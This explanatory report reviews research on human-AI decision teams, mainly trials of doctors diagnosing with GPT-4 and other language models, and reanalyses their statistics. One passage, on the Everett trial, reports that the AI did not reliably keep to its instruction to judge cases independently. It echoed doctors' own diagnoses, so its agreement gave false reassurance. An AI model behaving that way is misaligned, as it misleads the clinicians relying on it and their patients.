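Campagner and colleagues define two conditions that together determine whether a team has synergy across a whole set of decisions. *Human correction* holds when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the person against the AI. *Algorithmic correction* holds when the person's first judgment is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the AI against that judgment. They prove that if nobody rejects an answer that the person and the AI share, the team has synergy exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also the better partner, the team has synergy exactly when human correction holds.

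The proof applies to any decision with two options and a known right answer, however people make it. A team whose overrides are wrong at least half the time can't achieve synergy with a stronger AI, even if its members are experts. Synergy remains possible with any AI that makes mistakes. Because human correction is an average, a team can meet that condition while making many overrides that the evidence didn't justify.

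Campagner and colleagues compared their conditions with data from seven clinical studies, including the knee scans and ECGs described earlier. Three others come from a project in which 274 medical professionals from across Europe assessed endoscopy videos for possible bleeding, inflammation of the small bowel, or ulcerative colitis. In another, 21 endoscopists judged 504 clips of colorectal lesions, and in the last, orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays.

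The published counts also give a likelihood ratio for the clinicians' overrides. In the bleeding study, clinicians correctly overrode 49% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 16% of its right answers, a ratio of 3.0. Because the AI was right 83% of the time, the ratio had to be 5.0 for the overrides to correct as many errors as they introduced.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Ratio needed | Ratio of the overrides |
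|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.7 | 7.6 |

The last two columns have to agree with the scores, because a team beats its AI exactly when its override ratio exceeds the ratio needed. They also show how much the AI's accuracy matters. The AI in the colorectal study was right 73% of the time, as in the hotel reviews, so overrides had to exceed a ratio of only 2.7 to improve on it. The clinicians in the bleeding, knee and small-bowel studies did worse than their own AIs because those AIs were more accurate. Their overrides would have been good enough to improve on an AI like the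 colorectal one, if they had gone on overriding in the same way.

The AI beat the clinicians in all four studies without synergy, and Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong AI wears away people's willingness to correct it, so they miss its errors. They borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's phrase "broken leg" for the cases that people ought to catch, where a person knows something decisive that the formula doesn't. (If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you know that he has just broken his leg, you should overrule the formula.)

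The counts don't really fit that account. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, clinicians who began with the right diagnosis kept it against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time. In the three studies with synergy, they did so 64% to 90% of the time, so there is no sign that stronger AIs made clinicians more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis. The groups differed more clearly in how often clinicians accepted correct advice. Those who began with a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's right one in only 16% to 41% of cases in the four studies with stronger AIs, compared with 77% for colorectal lesions and 81% for spinal X-rays in the studies with synergy. In the third study with synergy, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians switched just 34% of the time, but they were more accurate than their AI to start with, so they needed its help less. The teams that did worse than their AI look more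 like the invented reviewer, who keeps overriding a strong AI as if it were a weak one.

Seven studies, some of them small, can't settle this. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images. Seven orthopedists reading each image once would make 84 decisions, but the published counts include 288. Only the X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI. The other five used a simulated one, whose mistakes may be harder or easier for doctors to spot than a real AI's.

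### Why two honest confidence scores aren't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team that tries to avoid bad overrides by following whichever partner is more confident can still do badly. This can happen even when both partners are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the predictions they make with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

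Here is an invented case in which each partner is either confident (80%) or unsure (60%):

| Out of 100 reviews | Person | AI | Follow the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | confident, right | confident, right | right |
| 15 | unsure, right | confident, wrong | wrong |
| 15 | confident, wrong | unsure, right | wrong |
| 10 | unsure, wrong | unsure, wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **75** | **75** | **60** |

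Both partners are calibrated. Each is confident about 75 reviews and gets 60 of them right (80%), and is unsure about 25 and gets 15 right (60%). Yet following the more confident partner, or averaging their probabilities, gives 60 right answers, 15 fewer than either partner gets alone. Each partner's 80% is accurate across all its confident answers, but every confident answer that the other partner disputes is wrong.

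Peng and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for combining the partners' judgments avoids this problem in every situation. Their theorem covers any rule that takes the partners' calibrated probabilities for a case and returns one of two answers. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same partner, it will do worse than both partners in some situation.

Campagner and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules of this sort, but it proves less than that. A rule may produce synergy in one hospital and a loss in another, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers both. The exception is that it is always safe to let one partner decide and have the other step in only when completely certain, because a calibrated partner who is completely certain can't be wrong. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the 5% of mistakes might all fall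 in the cases where the two disagree.

A team can get around the theorem in two ways. If the partners' errors are independent, their confidence remains a reliable guide when they disagree, and the likelihood-ratio rule works as described above. Peng and colleagues doubt that a person's and an AI's errors can be assumed to be independent. The other way is to collect records of past cases with both partners' predictions and the right answers. In the invented case, these records would show that the unsure partner is right in every disagreement, and a team that followed that partner would get 90 out of 100.

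### When both make the same mistakes

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate how much two partners' mistakes can overlap before teaming up stops helping. They measure the overlap with the *error correlation*, which is 0 when the partners' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both are always wrong on the same cases. In their model, each partner receives a noisy signal about the right answer and is more confident when the signal is stronger. They derive a threshold for the error correlation and claim that, above it, no way of combining the two answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. For equally accurate partners not far above chance, they put the threshold at roughly the partners' accuracy. The threshold falls when there are more answers to choose from, and with ten it is about a third of that level.

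Guo and colleagues tested the threshold on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, using photographs in 16 categories. Where the error correlation was below the threshold, combining the answers gained 4.2 percentage points on average. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that most real teams fall above the threshold and that this is why synergy is rare, but in their data slightly more than half the pairs were below it.

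The formula calls for more caution than the data. Guo and colleagues say it is exact only when accuracy is near chance, and it does fail elsewhere. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also explain that nearly perfect partners need almost no error correlation, which conflicts with a threshold that rises with accuracy.

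The claim of strict impossibility also looks too strong. In one of their examples, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and combining their confidence supposedly can't improve their accuracy. If the noise in their signals follows a joint bell curve, adding the signals would still cancel a little of the noise and raise accuracy to about 75.2%. That gain is too small to matter in practice, so the warning about shared mistakes still holds. As Guo and colleagues point out, the result doesn't cover discussions in which people arrive at an answer that neither partner had at first.

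All these calculations take the AI's accuracy as known, but the people judging hotel reviews had been given the wrong figure for it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely do without knowing how good the AI is. They aim only for augmentation, meaning a rule that never does worse than ignoring the AI and sometimes does better. They study numerical estimates, such as forecasts, and assume the person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how those estimates tend to relate to the AI's.

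If the two partners' errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, such a rule exists as long as the AI's estimates have at least some minimum relationship with the truth. The person works out which part of the AI's estimate they could have predicted from their own, and moves their estimate a small way toward whatever is left over. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when

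**shared error < AI's minimum relationship with the truth × share of the person's estimate that is noise**

where the first two quantities are covariances, a measure of how far two things vary together. If the AI's minimum is 0.4 and half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the shared error has to stay below 0.2. For a more skilled person, with only a tenth of the variation due to noise, the limit drops to 0.04. So the better the person is, the harder it becomes to justify using an AI of unknown quality that shares their mistakes.

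Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with language models' forecasts and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

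## The 2024 trial of doctors diagnosing with GPT-4

In the hotel-review experiment, people with an AI automatically saw its answer to every item. A chatbot responds only to what someone types, so two people with the same chatbot can get very different help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of this kind of help with 50 doctors. Half of them could use GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

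The evidence for the 92% is much weaker than the evidence for the other two figures, and none of the three is the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The doctors may still have been better off copying GPT-4's answers, as the figures seem to show.

### Six patients in an hour

Goh and colleagues ran the trial between November 29 and December 29, 2023. They recruited the 50 doctors through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Of these, 26 were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, still in training. Forty-four worked in internal medicine. Twenty-nine used the chatbot less than once a month, including eight who had never tried it.

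Both groups could use their usual references, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, but the control group was told not to use language models. Goh and colleagues deliberately gave the other group a ChatGPT account without training in how to use it, because hospitals were giving their staff chatbots in much the same way. The doctors each had an hour to work through up to six written cases in random order, and were told to put quality ahead of finishing.

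The cases came from a set of 105, based on real patients, that researchers had used in the 1990s to test computer programs for diagnosis. The set had never been made public, so the cases could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four of the trial's researchers picked six cases, avoiding easy ones and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced some phrases that would have given the answer away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

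The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times, describes one of the six cases, which the researchers have since published as an example. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He feels feverish and tired, and his blood tests show new anemia and signs of kidney trouble. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block blood vessels.

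### What earned points

For each case, the doctors filled in a grid adapted from *structured reflection*, an exercise in which doctors write down what supports and what contradicts each diagnosis they are considering. Goh and colleagues turned the exercise into a test by scoring the whole grid:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
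| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 to 2 per diagnosis |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 0 to 2 per diagnosis |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one |
| Up to three next steps, such as tests | 0 to 2, depending on correctness |

Doctors can earn 12 points for the findings for and against their three possible diagnoses, but only 2 for the final diagnosis. Suppose one doctor correctly decides that the man with the painful calves has cholesterol embolism and does everything else well, but leaves the boxes for contrary findings empty. She would lose 6 points. A second doctor who fills in every box correctly and lists cholesterol embolism as a possibility, but settles on a plausible wrong alternative, would lose 1 point and so score five points more than she does.

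Scoring this way is reasonable because a doctor who reaches the right answer by luck may not reach it next time, and contrary findings should make her reconsider. But the score isn't accuracy, so a gap of 16 percentage points doesn't mean 16 more misdiagnosed patients per hundred. Subtracting wrong overrides from right ones doesn't work here either, because an answer can be partly right.

Three experienced doctors from the research team graded the answers. Two of them scored each answer independently, without knowing which group it came from. They met to discuss any scores more than 10% apart. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for no better than chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.66, which is typical for research on diagnosis.

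GPT-4's answers were mixed in with the doctors', but the graders might have recognized some of them by their style. Several of the same researchers guarded against this more carefully in a later experiment with emergency patients, reported in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). They reduced every answer to a plain list of up to five diagnoses, because people and language models write such lists differently. When asked to guess the source, their two graders chose "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. Goh and colleagues describe no such step.

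### Doctors with and without GPT-4

The doctors completed 244 cases, 125 with GPT-4 available and 119 without. These are the main results:

| | With GPT-4 | Without | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all doctors | 76% | 74% | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Attending physicians | 79% | 75% | +0.5 |
| Residents | 76% | 74% | +3 (−6 to 11) |
| Used the chatbot less than monthly | 76% | 76% | −0.5 (−8 to 7) |
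| Used it more often | 79% | 74% | +5 (−7 to 16) |
| Median time per case | 519 seconds | 565 seconds | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model that allows for harder cases and stronger doctors, so they don't match a simple subtraction of the medians. (The article gives the interval for attending physicians as −9 to 1. That is probably a misprint for −9 to 10, since an interval like this should be centered on its estimate.)

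Goh and colleagues planned to recruit enough doctors to have a good chance of detecting an 8-point difference, which is also the top of the interval. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, correctly concludes that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that it doesn't show the two ways of working are equally good. The results are also compatible with a small loss.

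Doctors who already used the chatbot at least monthly had the most encouraging results. With GPT-4, they scored 5 points higher and finished each case about 140 seconds sooner. But the GPT-4 group included only nine such doctors, and the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. It is reasonable to expect practice to help, but these results don't establish that it does.

The results for the final diagnosis are less settled than the headline suggests. Goh and colleagues compared the odds of a correct diagnosis (the number of right answers for each wrong one) with and without GPT-4. When they counted partly correct diagnoses as right, the odds were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (0.9 to 4.0). When they graded partly correct diagnoses separately, the ratio was 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8).

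If doctors without GPT-4 got 70% of final diagnoses at least partly right, odds 1.9 times as high would raise that to about 82%, and the first interval would run from 68% to 90%. The trial was therefore too small to show whether GPT-4 made doctors slightly worse or much better at the final diagnosis, which is probably the part of the answer a patient would care about most.

### Where the 92% comes from

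To test GPT-4 alone, Goh and colleagues wrote a prompt, revised it over several rounds, and used the same wording for all six cases. They gave GPT-4 each full vignette and its questions, ran each case three times in separate sessions, and left the replies unedited. The median score across the 18 replies was 92%. In the statistical model, GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

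The interval is so wide partly because the statistical model treats GPT-4 as a single participant who took the test three times. This is sensible, because three runs of one system aren't equivalent to tests of three different doctors. The comparison was also secondary and exploratory. The researchers designed the trial to compare the two groups of doctors, and they describe the AI's lead as unexpected.

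Goh and colleagues formally tested GPT-4's lead only against the doctors *without* it. Testing whether a team does worse than its AI requires a comparison with the doctors who had it. Goh and colleagues write that GPT-4 alone did significantly better than both groups, and others have repeated the claim. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial of structured ways to work with a chatbot, gives as its motivation that doctors using a language model did "significantly worse than the LLM alone".

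GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the control group, and the doctors who used it scored 2 points above, so GPT-4 was about 14 points ahead of them. The confidence interval for this gap should be about as wide as the one for GPT-4 against the control group, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of GPT-4 answers and the two groups of doctors were the same size. That gives an interval of roughly 0 to 28 points. The doctors with GPT-4 probably did score lower than GPT-4 alone, but this evidence is only borderline significant.

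Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, and graded it with the same rubric. Its median score was 97%. They estimated its lead over the doctors who had used GPT-4 at 18.6 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 39.3, and its lead over the control group at 20.2 points (−0.4 to 40.9). Neither difference is statistically significant, yet Brodeur and colleagues report "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". A near-perfect score from one run of one model on six cases is too little evidence for so firm a conclusion about these doctors, although the estimated lead is in the same direction as GPT-4's.

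Before the test began, clinicians had also done much of a doctor's work by examining the patients, ordering tests and writing up the relevant facts. In practice, the man with the painful calves might have forgotten to mention his recent heart procedure, or a doctor might never have asked about it. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, and they list interviewing patients and collecting information among the skills the cases left out. They also suggest that a doctor's knowledge of the setting matters. The 92% score is evidence that GPT-4 could reason well about written cases that people had prepared for it.

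### Losing points in the asking or in the using

Even with these reservations, the doctors gained surprisingly little. They got 2 of the 16 points that separated the control group from GPT-4, about an eighth of the way. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, teams with a stronger AI got a little under 60% of the way on average. (At the top of the trial's interval, 8 points, the doctors would have got halfway.)

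One reason may be that the doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%. GPT-4 gave those in response to the researchers' prompt, and the doctors saw only the replies to their own prompts. They could therefore have lost points either when they asked the chatbot for help or when they used its replies. If the replies they saw would have scored 80%, they lost 12 points in asking and 4 in using the replies, and better prompts would recover most of the loss. If those replies would have scored 90%, better prompts would recover at most 2 points. Goh and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers to their own prompt and the doctors' final answers, but not the replies the doctors saw, so the trial can't show how many points were lost at each stage.

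In their article, the researchers favor the first stage. They point out that small changes in a prompt can change a language model's output, and suggest either training doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made ones into hospital software. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, read the doctors' chats with GPT-4 and told the New York Times that the doctors "were treating it like a search engine for directed questions", such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realized that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer.

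Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, went back to those logs and put this explanation to the test. Their team included Chen and several others from the original trial. Logs and scores were available for 95 cases by 22 doctors, and the team sorted the cases by how much of the vignette the doctor had typed or pasted in:

| Approach | What the chatbot received |
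|---|---|
| Copy-paster | the entire vignette |
| Selective copy-paster | chosen sections of it |
| Summarizer | a summary in the doctor's own words |
| Searcher | short queries, at most a sentence long |

They expected that more information would lead to better replies and higher scores, but no approach, including pasting in the whole case, had significantly higher scores than the others. The two most common approaches were searching, as Chen had noticed, and copying the entire vignette. Many doctors therefore gave GPT-4 everything the researchers had given it and still didn't score significantly higher than the rest.

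This counts against the search-engine explanation but doesn't rule it out. The doctors chose their own approach, and they may have been more likely to paste in the whole case when they were stuck. With 95 cases split among four approaches, a real difference could also go undetected. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to paste in the whole case or to search would give a clearer answer.

Siden and colleagues had also hoped to classify how the prompts were worded, for instance by whether a doctor gave the chatbot a role or asked for a list of diagnoses, but they couldn't do it reliably from the logs. So there is some evidence that pasting in more of the case wasn't enough, but none on whether a better-worded request would have been.

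Interviews with a separate group of 22 doctors, who had tried GPT-4 on practice cases, suggest that the short queries were more deliberate than Chen's remark implies. Some worried that a whole case would overwhelm the chatbot. One disliked the feeling of "outsourcing all of my thinking". Siden and colleagues also found that doctors often searched when they already had a clear idea of their answer and needed only a fact or two to complete it. A doctor taught to paste in the whole case might still keep her original answer after reading GPT-4's response.

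### Did they reject correct advice?

Adam Rodman, another of the researchers, also read the logs and thinks this was the real problem. He told the New York Times, "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with." Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error and wasn't involved in the trial, found this plausible because people tend to be overconfident when they believe they are right. If so, the doctors wrongly overrode the AI, as clinicians did in the knee and ECG studies.

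Rodman's remark is more than a guess, because he had seen the conversations. But it is an impression, with no count of how often this happened or how often the doctors were right to disagree. The doctors also didn't have to give a diagnosis before opening the chatbot, so someone reading the logs can't always tell whether a doctor was defending an earlier idea. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

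Rodman's and Chen's explanations are also unlikely to apply to the same case. A doctor who asks only whether cirrhosis raises the risk of cancer gets no diagnosis to reject. Ignoring good advice is a more natural explanation for the doctors who pasted in the whole vignette, presumably got a full set of diagnoses back, and still scored no better than the rest. To help settle this, someone could use the logs to count the cases in which GPT-4 named the correct diagnosis but the doctor gave a different final answer.

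Even that count would miss points lost by doctors who agreed with GPT-4. A doctor could read GPT-4's full answer, accept its diagnosis, write a shorter version and lose several points without making any error of judgment. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says the lower scores mean that doctors "did not express as comprehensive a series of diagnoses-related reasoning steps". A chatbot can easily fill in every box. The doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of under nine minutes on each case, including reading it, and may not have wanted to spend that time typing out evidence against a diagnosis they had already dismissed.

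In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician who writes as allenlimd makes a stronger form of this complaint about Brodeur and colleagues' study. The physician mainly criticizes a different rubric, for treatment decisions, which gives points for each item on a long list and hardly ever penalizes unnecessary tests. The objection is weaker here because the diagnosis grid allows only three diagnoses and three next steps.

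allenlimd even counts the six diagnostic cases among the tests of focused judgment on which the newer model's advantage was "small or absent". But the estimated advantage was about 20 points. It missed statistical significance because the interval was so wide, which is no reason to call it small. How much of GPT-4's own lead came from thoroughness is equally unclear. Comparing its scores with the doctors' box by box would help, since a lead that came mostly from the boxes for supporting and contrary findings would mean something quite different from a lead in final diagnoses.

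## Later trials of doctors with language models

In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only about 2 points, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher. Later trials have mostly found larger gains, and some assisted doctors came close to the AI's own score. But in four later trials that also scored the AI alone, qualified doctors with AI help never beat the AI on the trial's main measure.

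### Choosing tests and treatments

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports a trial that began one day after the first. It studied *management reasoning*, which means deciding what to do for a patient. If a doctor finds a two-centimeter lump in a patient's lung, it may well be cancer, but the best next step depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy makes sense for someone in hospital who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may suit someone with a short time to live.

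The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Each doctor had an hour for five cases based on real patients. The information arrived in stages, so the doctors had to revise their plans as they went. A panel of experts had agreed on the scoring criteria in advance.

Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjustment for the mix of doctors and cases, doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Both groups had the same resources as their counterparts in the 2024 trial and again got hardly any training, but this time the doctors with GPT-4 scored almost as well as GPT-4 alone.

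The researchers describe the assisted doctors' scores as comparable to GPT-4's. The averages are close, but the interval for the difference runs from 9 points below GPT-4 to 7 points above it. It is this wide because GPT-4's score rests on only 25 answers (five attempts at each case). A 9-point shortfall would be larger than GPT-4's estimated lead over unassisted doctors. In the 2024 trial, the estimated shortfall was about 14 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 28, so the two trials disagree less than their averages suggest.

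The scoring may also have made GPT-4 easier to use well. Graders gave points for right answers, up to a maximum for each question, and deducted none for wrong ones. On an open question, a doctor who copied GPT-4's whole answer and added her own ideas would score at least as high as GPT-4. The two averages were almost equal, so if doctors added good ideas that GPT-4 had missed, they must have left out about as many of its good ones.

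Longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment probably goes too far, since a doctor may write more because GPT-4 has reminded her of something important. Still, part of the gain may have come from more thorough answers rather than better decisions.

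Because wrong answers did not affect the score, the researchers also had graders rate the answers for possible harm. The graders judged 4.2% of the answers given with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of those given without it. They judged 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively, capable of causing severe harm. These differences are small, and the ratings were exploratory. Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but still scored 5.4 points higher after adjustment for time.

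### When the AI gives its opinion first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases and the 19-point grid from the 2024 trial. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 beforehand, and one of them began each session by showing the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so the doctors didn't have to work out how to use the chatbot. Seventy doctors took part in December 2024 and January 2025.

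Twenty-seven of them used an *AI-first* workflow. They pasted in the case, read the AI's analysis, and then wrote their own answers. The other 43 used an *AI-second* workflow. They first answered with their usual resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

The AI listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, although the doctors had to give only three of each. It could then produce a *synthesis*, a table of all the diagnoses that showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each one, with a short critique giving the evidence for and against it. For the man with painful calves, the table might list inflamed blood vessels as the doctor's idea and cholesterol embolism as the AI's, and note that his recent artery procedure makes the embolism more likely. The doctor could then question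 the AI about the table before settling on an answer.

AI-second doctors got the synthesis automatically, except in about 10% of cases, when the AI left it out. For AI-first doctors it was optional.

Doctors in the AI-first group averaged 85% and those in the AI-second group 82%. Before consulting the AI, the AI-second group averaged 75% with usual resources. Everett and colleagues give two scores for the AI alone, 90% and 87%. The 90% appears to be a rounded median of 89.5%, and the 87% an average. Since the doctors' scores are averages, 87% is the fairer comparison. The AI-first group scored 2 points below it and the AI-second group 5 points below, and neither gap is statistically significant.

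(The AI's score may be slightly too low. Nobody had told it to put its seven next steps in order of importance, and the researchers simply graded the first three.)

#### A smaller loss when the doctors see the full answer

This trial helps show whether doctors in the 2024 trial lost points when asking GPT-4 for help or when using its replies, which that trial left open. Everett and colleagues scored 30 of the AI's replies from the AI-first doctors' sessions. The replies averaged 87% and the doctors scored 85%, so they lost very little when using them. If the doctors in 2024 were similar, most of their loss came from asking.

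That seems to conflict with Siden and colleagues' finding that doctors who pasted in whole cases in 2024 scored no higher than the others. The content of the replies may explain the difference. The custom instructions produced a ranked list with the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which is what earned points on the grid. A doctor who pasted the same case into ordinary ChatGPT might have got a good discussion but still had to fill in half the boxes herself.

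Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, since the AI-alone score and the doctors' baseline were both close to those of 2024. But fewer of the doctors were new to generative AI; about 8% had never used it, compared with 32% who were first-time users in the earlier trial. Also, no group got ordinary ChatGPT with a demonstration of how to paste in the case, which would have shown how much the synthesis added. The AI-first doctors did at least as well even though the synthesis was optional for them, so most of the improvement may have come from showing doctors a complete answer.

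The gain in the AI-second group has another weakness: those doctors looked at every case twice, so some might have improved even without AI. The 9.9-point gain in the AI-first group is better evidence because it comes from comparing different doctors, each of whom answered once.

#### Better diagnoses or fuller boxes?

Only 4 of the 19 points in the grid are for the final diagnosis and the next steps. If the doctors had gained only on the other 15, one could suspect that the AI had merely helped them fill in boxes. The published counts allow a rough check for the AI-second group:

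| Change in the four-point part after seeing the AI | Cases |
|---|---|
| Up by 4 points | 8 |
| Up by 3 | 5 |
| Up by 2 | 16 |
| Up by 1 | 23 |
| No change | 83 |
| Down by 1 | 11 |
| Down by 2 | 1 |

For the final diagnosis and next steps, the increases add up to 102 points and the decreases to 13, a net gain of about 0.6 points per case. Scores on the whole grid rose by 6.8%, or about 1.3 points per case. Nearly half of the improvement came from the final diagnosis and next steps, although these make up only about a fifth of the grid. The doctors' decisions improved overall, but they got worse in about 8% of cases.

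#### Did the order matter?

Over the whole grid, the AI-first doctors scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second doctors, but the interval (−1.7 to 7.6) includes zero. Everett and colleagues planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

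One possible reason is that doctors find it harder to give up a diagnosis they have already written down. Another is that the doctor's answers may have influenced the AI. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't do so reliably. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers noticed this in the transcripts and then checked how often the AI's list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. The list contained all three in 3% of a sample of replies the AI wrote without seeing any doctor's answers, and in 48% of those it wrote after seeing them. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

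An AI that copies a doctor's ideas can seem to confirm them when it doesn't. Suppose an independent AI names the doctor's diagnosis 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI instead copies her diagnosis half the time and judges independently otherwise, it agrees in 90% of the cases where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong. The ratio drops to 1.5, but the doctor can't see this on the screen. A simple remedy would be to have the AI analyze the case in a separate session before it sees the doctor's answers.

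Input from doctors does not always make an AI worse. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, describes a gain when models received the pooled suggestions of several doctors. Pooling probably helps because it gives any one doctor's odd idea less weight.

The advantage of showing the AI's advice first would also depend on how good the AI is. If early advice has more influence, it will improve decisions when the AI scores 87% and worsen them when the AI is poor. The AI-first workflow also doesn't record the doctor's own first judgment, so a hospital that used it couldn't count how often its doctors gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

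### Google's model on published hard cases

Six cases are too few to represent medicine. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model with additional training on medical text, on 302 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published as diagnostic puzzles. For each case, two of 20 experienced internists each listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help and then revised their lists. During the revision, one could use search engines and reference works, and the other could use those and AMIE.

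The main measure was whether the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list:

| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without any help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis but hardly helped them rank it first. Compared with search, it raised the share of doctors' lists that included the right diagnosis by 7 percentage points, and the share that put it first by only 1. In a clinic, a longer list is useful if the doctor can order tests to narrow it down. A doctor who had to start treatment right away would have gained little more from AMIE than from a search engine.

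The table slightly understates AMIE's effect, because the doctors who used it happened to start with lower scores than those who used search. Doctors using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62 cases, or about 20 percentage points. Doctors using search added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8 points. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives a starting score of about 31% for the AMIE group and 36% for the search group.

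As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors didn't need much skill at prompting. The case was already in the chat window, and the researchers suggested an opening question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses with reasons. The doctors typed a median of two questions, usually about ten words long. So they probably saw a list much like the one AMIE produced alone, but they still scored 7 points lower than AMIE did alone.

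The doctors could have avoided the shortfall quite easily. After using AMIE, they listed an average of 7.6 diagnoses, which usually left room for two more in a list of ten. AMIE still scored 59.4% when McDuff and colleagues cut its lists to the same length as the doctors', so its advantage didn't come from giving more answers.

McDuff and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap, based partly on interviews with the doctors. Doctors tended to stick to their first list, perhaps more so because the study had made them write one. Their follow-up questions sometimes led AMIE toward conclusions that the evidence didn't support. AMIE also did little to help them judge when it was unsure. The doctors described their role as filtering out wrong or irrelevant suggestions, but judging by the scores, they seem to have filtered out some correct ones too.

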